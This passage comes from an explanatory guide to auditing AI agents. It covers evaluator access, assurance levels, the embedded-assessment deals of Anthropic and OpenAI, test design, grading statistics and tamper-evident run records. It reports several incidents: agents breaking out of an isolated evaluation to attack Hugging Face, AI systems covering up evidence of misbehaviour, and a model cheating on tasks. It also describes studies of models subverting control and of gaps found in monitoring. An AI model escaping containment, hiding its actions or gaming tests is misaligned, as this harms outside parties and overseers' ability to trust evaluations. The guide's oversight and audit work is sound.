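| Staff interviews | Learn how people make decisions in practice | Whether a recollection is accurate |

Black-box access lets an auditor use the model only through its interface. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the numerical scores the model uses to pick its next word. White-box access also includes the weights and the activity inside the model as it runs. An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model to see whether its trained refusals mask a dangerous ability.

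When an audit covers the company itself, access to documents and staff matters as much as access to the model. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that rested on this non-public evidence, so that readers could see which findings they had to take on trust.

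Contracts often give the auditor a sample of the logs, and both the size of the sample and who chooses it matter. Suppose the invoice agent concealed a wrong payment in 20 of its past runs, and the auditor gets a random 5% of all its past runs. The chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is about 0.95^20, or 36%. With a random 20% sample, it falls to about 1%. Neither calculation applies if the developer picks the runs.

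Developers have good reasons to limit access. Somebody could steal trade secrets from an outside evaluator's laptop, and the same evaluator may work for a competitor next month. METR (2026) describes some of its precautions: staff log in with physical or device-based keys, most services accept only approved devices, and researchers can read runs only from models they have permission to see. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

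For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They add that the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then train later models to pass them. One way to do this is to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the auditor can run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

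### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which link an auditor's access to its confidence in its conclusions. The levels do not measure how safe the agent is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

An AAL-1 audit, which gives limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks. The auditor uses several versions of the model through an interface, reads their reasoning and can switch safety filters on and off. It also gets an organisation chart, some documents about the system, and written statements from the company, which it mostly accepts without checking. It might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the agent could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It could easily miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and it would miss anything the company chose to hide.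 METR's ten days on Opus 5.5 were closest to this level.

At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor spends at least several months and bases its conclusions on evidence it has gathered itself. It gets grey-box access, records of how the company used its computing power and samples of logs, and it interviews staff from different departments. It also repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the system it examined is the one customers get. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but the audit can still miss determined fraud and problems outside the sampled areas.

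A company at AAL-3 (high assurance) lets auditors examine any model, process or decision over several years. The auditors have white-box access and continuous monitoring, and can read internal messages about safety. They could state, for example, that the company had conducted no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Their conclusion is very likely to be true unless somebody has compromised the monitoring or several parties have conspired.

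At AAL-4 (very high assurance), auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings without warning, test hardware for tampering and look for unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, a new method of evasion or chips compromised before delivery could defeat the auditors.

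In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought the top two levels might become feasible during 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. The lowest estimate is six times the cost of the $50,000 audit imagined earlier for the invoice agent.

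The levels mainly help a commissioner check the wording of claims about an audit. A developer that bought three weeks of interface testing, for example, shouldn't announce that auditors have confirmed its safety practices. The levels are less useful for grading real contracts, because an audit's depth of access and length don't always fit the same level. An auditor might have an employee's access for a month, which is deeper access than in AAL-1 but a shorter audit than in AAL-2.

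### Anthropic's three tiers

Publication was the hardest term to settle in the agreements of autumn 2026. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same fact about how a company trains its models can be valuable to a competitor and essential to judging the risk.

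On 15 October, Anthropic announced a three-tier system for evaluators' access and publication rights. In the lowest tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. In the middle tier, the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact the text, but the evaluator can challenge redactions in public. The top tier provides similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

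METR is in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

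SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting small with a new evaluator, particularly on weapons. But until it widens those rights, a reader who sees no criticism from SecureBio can't tell whether SecureBio had none or wasn't allowed to publish it.

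Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment show that a company can remove a lot even under a narrow right to redact. METR's right to object in public lets it tell readers that something important is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's word for what the missing material showed.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI published its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four assessors has its own subject and terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's team will look for training rewards that encourage such subversion, try to provoke it in tests, search for it in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and examine whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.

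Apollo will publish two reports. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

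For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If Apollo has no access to those logs and OpenAI won't attest to the gap, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against one employee's faulty memory, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can report facts that nobody wrote down, and learning such facts is the main reason to interview people.

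Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests that OpenAI doesn't publish, many records of earlier runs, and documents arguing that a model is safe. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

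At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about such models. If it found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its users, the finding would go to OpenAI and, in an unredacted report, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. This restriction is serious because OpenAI set up the programme to examine models during training and internal use.

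METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample its checkpoints and records. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing its scope. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. This looks like contract work to thezvi, and is mostly supplementation in the Forum's terms.

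| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can dispute redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Similar to risk assessment staff, with three exclusions | Similar to the middle tier |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; redactions on request; attestation rule for what employees say |
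| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs | Redactions on request; nothing on internal-only models |

The agreements also differ in length. Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to an ongoing arrangement.

### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

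Transluce says its access is not comparable to the employee-level access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It seemed to her that only two of the assessors had permission to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

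Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The article discloses that Mother Jones's parent company has sued OpenAI. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

In its October proposals, METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to tell readers about redactions and limits on access. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

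OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about things they learned informally. The company also said its protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code and training data and talk with the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

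Some of these limits do little harm. Apollo can study whether training rewarded subversion without reading anyone's messages, and Anthropic also keeps some material from METR. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. The approved list is the hardest limit to defend, because an employee with something awkward to report is unlikely to report it if the company has to join the conversation.

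This concern grew when OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety; thezvi leaves open whether that was justified. The researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to conceal whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

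It's unclear from these accounts whether the three broke a rule. If they did, OpenAI had a legitimate interest in enforcing it. Either way, other employees know what happened to colleagues who worked with outsiders, and some may now say less in an interview. An auditor can't correct for this afterwards, so the contract should specify what employees are free to discuss.

### Clauses to settle before testing starts

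A commissioner can start from AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. METR (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The forum has since endorsed embedded assessments too, and set out minimum conditions for making them credible.

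For an agent such as the invoice payer, the contract should cover at least these points:

- The auditor answers a written question, and the contract states whether it will check the developer's tests or run its own.
- The developer names the checkpoint, harness and safeguards, and tells the auditor before changing any of them.
- The testing period starts when the auditor has working access, so that delays by the developer don't shorten it.
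- The developer answers requests for more access by a fixed deadline and gives reasons for a refusal. The auditor lists refusals in its report.
- The auditor chooses whom to interview, in private, and the developer promises not to punish anyone for answering.
- The auditor keeps confidential material where the contract specifies, and the developer doesn't watch the tests.
- The developer can redact only named kinds of information, by a fixed date. The auditor can publish its view of whether a redaction affects the conclusions.
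- The auditor can publish unfavourable findings without approval, and the contract states whether this includes findings about unreleased versions.
- Both sides name the person who must hear at once about a serious danger, and the board or public authority the auditor can turn to if that person does nothing.

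## Testing the agent and computing the score

After both sides sign the contract, the auditor should write a test plan before it sees any results. The plan fixes the agent's checkpoint, harness, tools, budget and safeguards, as well as the tasks, number of runs, grading rules and score calculation. If the auditor leaves some of these open until the results arrive, it can usually find a choice that improves the score, and may make that choice without meaning to mislead anyone.

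### Fixing the system under test

Two checkpoints sold under the same name can score differently. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint AISI received later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

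The harness, the software environment in which an agent runs, can also affect the score, though sometimes less than people expect. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in two harnesses, its own Vivaria and AISI's Inspect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness. The other three models showed no clear difference.

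The budget is the most time or computing an agent may use on a task. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short cybersecurity exercises so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that results under this limit understate what recent models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt under the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the simulated network, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. The score of 3 out of 10 therefore applies to that budget, and an attacker who used more tokens might succeed more often.

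For the invoice agent, the plan should list every tool and safeguard in the version on sale. If the agent can look up past payments in the test harness but not in the customers' version, the auditor has tested a different agent from the one being sold.

### Choosing the tasks

The mix of tasks can change the score even when the agent stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent gets 97% of ordinary invoices right but only 72% of unusual ones, such as those in a foreign currency. Its expected score is 92% on a test with 80 ordinary and 20 unusual invoices, about 96% with 95 ordinary and 5 unusual, and about 85% with 50 of each. The auditor should find out what customers' invoices look like before choosing the mix, and report a separate score for each kind.

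Test environments also tend to be simpler than the settings where people use agents. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A failure can be just as hard to interpret. In April the model did not complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

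The auditor should try each task itself, or have a competent person do so, to make sure the task is possible and the instructions are clear. It should also keep most tasks private, because a model may have seen a published task and its solution during training. About 85% of METR's tasks are private.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

An agent tested with real tools may use them on systems outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI later paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks.

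METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident and about patterns in agent risks across the industry. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security, because AI systems have started covering up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

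Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for a test from which the agent cannot reach anything valuable. For the invoice agent, the auditor can create a fake bank, fake suppliers and email addresses that deliver only to a test mailbox. Before the first run, the auditor should remove any working passwords, block outside connections and have someone other than the agent's developer check that the block works. A named person should be able to stop every run at once and know whom to call if something gets out.

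These precautions can make a test less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web may do worse with a saved copy of a few hundred pages. The auditor can partly make up for this by saving more pages. Still, the less realistic test is the better choice when the agent might attack outsiders.

### Bringing out the agent's best performance

Elicitation is an auditor's effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. A model that can do a task may still fail it by calling a tool incorrectly or submitting a correct answer in the wrong format. An auditor who wants to know what the model can do has to remove such failures.

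METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes testing a model in two stages. METR first chooses a harness and adjusts it to fix spurious failures, using a small development set of tasks. It then runs the model on a larger, separate test set. If METR adjusted the harness on the test set, the harness might suit little beyond those tasks, and the score would be too high. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR slightly modified its usual harness for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Such changes can make a comparison fairer to each model but also give the auditor more room for judgement.

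The right amount of elicitation depends on what the auditor wants to know. If five of the invoice agent's eight failures happened because the harness cut off a slow database, fixing the harness might raise the score from 92 to 97. The higher score would better measure the model's ability, but if customers will receive the same faulty harness, 92 is the better estimate of what they will experience.

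When testing for a dangerous ability, an auditor should worry more about eliciting too little of it than too much, because an attacker can try several prompts and harnesses and retry after a failure. If an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. In an audit of reliability, the 30% success rate on a single attempt matters more, because a task such as processing a customer's payment has to be done right the first time.

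### Repeating the runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run per task can mislead. METR launches six independent runs for each task, or about 1,000 in all. In theory these take about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks often force METR to restart, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Extra runs on the same task make a score less precise than the same number of runs on new tasks would. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, six runs on each of 100 tasks of this length (600 runs in total) would estimate its average success rate about as precisely as one run on each of 138. Repeated runs are still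 useful for finding out whether the agent is consistent on a particular task.

The plan also needs a rule for runs that don't finish. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 runs and fails in 10, and the auditor stops another 10 because the agent tried to leave the test environment. The success rate is 89% (80 out of 90) if the auditor drops the stopped runs, and 80% if it counts them as failures. The auditor can reasonably drop a run because its own server crashed, but it should normally count a run that ended because of the agent's behaviour.

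### Grading, and the errors graders make

Auditors usually grade coding tasks by running a program that tests the agent's work. This is fast and consistent, but the program can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, was for a while a standard test of coding agents. The agent gets a description of a fault and has to change the code. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the agent never sees.

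OpenAI helped create the set in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each problem. In a second audit, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these problems.

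Some tests were too narrow. One called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault, but its tests also checked repairs to two others. OpenAI found narrow tests in 35.5% of the audited problems, wide tests in 18.8%, and other flaws in another 5.1%.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them, not to the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the last few points below that ceiling were weak evidence of coding ability.

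Grading errors can also raise scores, but OpenAI's audit was less suited to finding those. Its reviewers looked at problems that o3 often failed, and tests that accept bad code are more likely to show up among problems that it passed. OpenAI did find another reason to distrust high scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a detail that the hidden test required. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

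OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A later review found flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. If that share holds for the public tasks, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the flawed ones to reach 80.3%.

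An auditor can estimate the errors of its own grading program by having people grade a random sample of runs, including runs the program passed. Suppose the program that grades the invoice agent passes every correct payment and half the incorrect ones. If the agent actually succeeds in 84 of 100 runs, the program also passes 8 of the 16 failures and reports 92 successes. An auditor who checks only the eight reported failures will find them all graded correctly and miss the other eight.

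Human graders make mistakes too, and they may disagree about what counts as success. The auditor can have two people grade the same runs without seeing each other's marks, then have a third settle the disagreements. If the two graders disagree often, the grading instructions probably need rewriting, and the auditor should regrade all the runs under the new ones.

### The success rate and its margin of error

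The simplest score is the success rate k/n, the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs. Three successes in ten runs give 30%. But an agent with a long-run success rate of 50% will fairly often succeed in only three of ten runs, so the auditor should also report a range.

One good way to calculate this range is the Wilson interval. It contains every long-run success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, which for a 95% interval means every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. If auditors repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. With z = 1.96, the formulas are:

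- middle of the interval = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)
- distance from the middle to either end = z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The first formula in effect adds almost two imaginary successes and almost two imaginary failures to the data. This moves extreme results towards 50%, especially when there are few runs. For AISI's April result, the midpoint is (3 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84), or about 36%, and the interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side, from 11% to 60%.

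| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Invoice agent: 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| Invoice agent, if tested on more invoices: 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90% to 94% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap from 31% to 60%. This overlap doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good, but the difference between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence that one is better. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would occur about 37% of the time.

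AISI had other reasons to think the newer checkpoint was stronger. The checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that simulation before. An auditor can also compare the average number of the 32 steps each agent completed, because a count of finished attacks treats an agent that stopped at step 31 and one that stopped at step 2 as equal failures.

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 on the same network show why a small change in the number of successful runs deserves little weight. Digital Today reported a first result of 2 in 10, with an interval of 6% to 51%, and in May AISI gave the result as 3 in 10. This 50% increase comes from one more successful run.

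At 10,000 invoices a day, the invoice agent's interval of 85% to 96% allows for about 400 to 1,500 wrong payments. The interval covers only the chance variation in which invoices were sampled from a pool of similar ones. It doesn't account for a faulty grader, a different harness or an unusual mix of customers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### When no run fails

Auditors may find no failures, especially when they look for something rare, such as an agent paying money into a stranger's account. If an auditor sees no such payment in 300 independent runs, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could still be well above zero.

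To find an upper bound, the auditor asks how high the failure rate could be before 300 clean runs became a surprise. If the agent fails in a fraction q of its runs, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − q)^300. This falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. (This bound is one-sided. The two-sided Wilson interval for the same result reaches up to about 1.3%.)

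At a failure rate of 1%, the invoice agent would fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 invoices, a total its 500 customers would reach in ten days. The true number of failures may well be far lower, perhaps zero, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show that.

The bound is approximately 3/n. To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would be too expensive for most audits of long tasks. When a failure is serious and rare, spending some of the money on making it impossible is usually better. For example, having the bank reject payments to unknown accounts protects customers more reliably than testing the agent on another thousand invoices.

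The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble the test. This assumption fails if a thief studies the agent and designs an invoice to fool it. An auditor therefore needs people to attack the agent, and should report their findings separately from the results of the random runs.

### METR's time horizon

Success rates are hard to compare across test suites because one suite may be much easier than another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's solution, which is to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

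METR hires experienced professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on experts' estimates. It then runs the agent on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula, which in a slightly simpler form is

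success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR chooses h and β so that the curve best fits the agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

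An agent with a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1 should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It should reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds or less, so the two-hour figure would badly mislead a customer who needs a dependable agent. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, but not for 99%, because a 99% estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

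The horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though it is easy to mistake for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person is someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, so an employee who knows the project might need much less time. One of the method's main authors complains in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

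### Why a few long tasks matter so much

To find where the curve crosses one half, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly completes and harder ones that it mostly fails. It has had too few of the harder ones for recent models. In January 2026 its suite had 228 tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None took longer than 30 hours.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. High scores on a few machine-learning tasks accounted for almost all of the difference.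 Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was better. The actual failures had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% success at a longer task length than the steeper curve fitted without them.

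The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of several of the tasks it lists as longest, which would make the best models look better than they are. One rough correction lowers recent horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

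Grading can affect the score more than all of this. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. When METR counted those runs as failures, as it normally does, the horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks and gave a horizon of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects claims about the speed of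 progress more than it affects the ranking of two models tested on the same tasks.

AISI has a similar problem with its cybersecurity exercises, only six of which take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token limit, so AISI couldn't tell at what length the model would start to fail. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

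In November 2026, METR extended its tests and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help METR locate the crossing point for stronger models. Scores on the open-ended tasks depend on people's opinions of the work, so METR will also have to find out how closely its graders agree.

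## Sealed run records and technical annexes

Two graders can compare their opinions of a run only if somebody kept a record of it. A customer or regulator who doubts a score months later needs the same record, and some reason to believe nobody has changed it. They also need the report's technical annex, where the auditor explains how it got from the runs to the score.

### What to record

For each run, the auditor should keep at least:

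- the run's number, its start and end times, and the full prompt and task
- the versions of the model, harness, tools and safeguards, with their settings and the budget
- every message, tool call and result in order, including failed calls, and the model's reasoning if the developer makes it available
- the state of the environment before and after the run
- the random seed, if there is one (the number that determines a program's random choices)
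- the final output, the grader's decision and any later correction
- the reason for leaving the run out of the score, if the auditor did so, and the rule in the test plan that allowed it

The state of the environment is easy to leave out of a run record. If the invoice agent paid a supplier $1,250, nobody can tell whether the payment was correct without the invoice and the purchase order as they were when the agent paid.

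There is no common format for such records. Slides from a 2026 meeting of the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards) list this as a gap. Several people have sent the IETF proposals, which differ mainly in whether they keep the content of a run. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, keep the messages, tool calls, results and reasoning. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, bans raw inputs and outputs from the record to protect privacy, and stores only short fingerprints of them. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, also relies on fingerprints but allows a short summary of each action. (SCITT is a planned IETF system for registering signed statements.)

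An auditor can't regrade a payment from the fingerprint of an invoice alone, so the audit also needs the raw data. Sharif's format lets operators keep that data in a separate system, linked to the record by number. An audit that uses this format has to store the raw data this way and keep it as safe as the record.

All three proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which the IETF hasn't endorsed. A draft expires after six months at most. The February version by Birkholz and colleagues expired on 29 August 2026, and Emirdag's April version expired on 15 October. Sharif's second version is valid until 19 February 2027. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a related design, also as an individual draft, which expires on 11 March 2027. In late May, an IETF session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and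 Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), was still only a proposal. A developer that advertises "IETF-compliant" agent logs is therefore following a proposal that the IETF hasn't adopted as a standard.

### How to seal a record

The auditor starts by computing a hash, a short string of fixed length, from a file of any length. SHA-256, the hash function that Emirdag and Sharif use, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

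The auditor chains the records by including the hash of each record in the next one, so anyone who changes an early record has to change all the later ones too. Separate hashes would also expose a change to a record, but a forger could get around them by replacing both the record and its hash.

The auditor then signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who steals the private key can sign forged records, so Emirdag requires operators to store it in tamper-resistant hardware and replace it at least once a year.

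The auditor's own clock is weak evidence of when a record existed, but an outside time-stamping authority can provide stronger evidence. The auditor sends it the record's hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the record. The token shows that the record existed by that time, though the auditor may have written it much earlier.

Finally, someone other than the developer keeps the chain. Emirdag calls this party the evidence custodian. The custodian can add records but never delete or reorder them, issues a receipt for each one, and has no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. Emirdag considers the protection void if the developer is also the custodian. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade evidence higher when its custody is independent. An auditor that runs its own tests has an interest in the records, so it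 too should leave a copy of the hashes with someone else.

### A chain of three records

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, but a toy version works the same way. Each record below contains one payment by the invoice agent. The record's fingerprint is the remainder when 31 times the previous fingerprint, plus the payment in dollars, is divided by 997. The first record uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

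| Record | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Sum before dividing | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 | 0 | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | $1,520 | 420 | 13,020 + 1,520 = 14,540 | 582 |
| 3 | $310 | 582 | 18,042 + 310 = 18,352 | 406 |

The second invoice was for $1,250, so the agent overpaid by $270. To hide this, somebody changes the payment in record 2 to $1,250. The fingerprint of record 2 is now 312. Record 3 still contains 582, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

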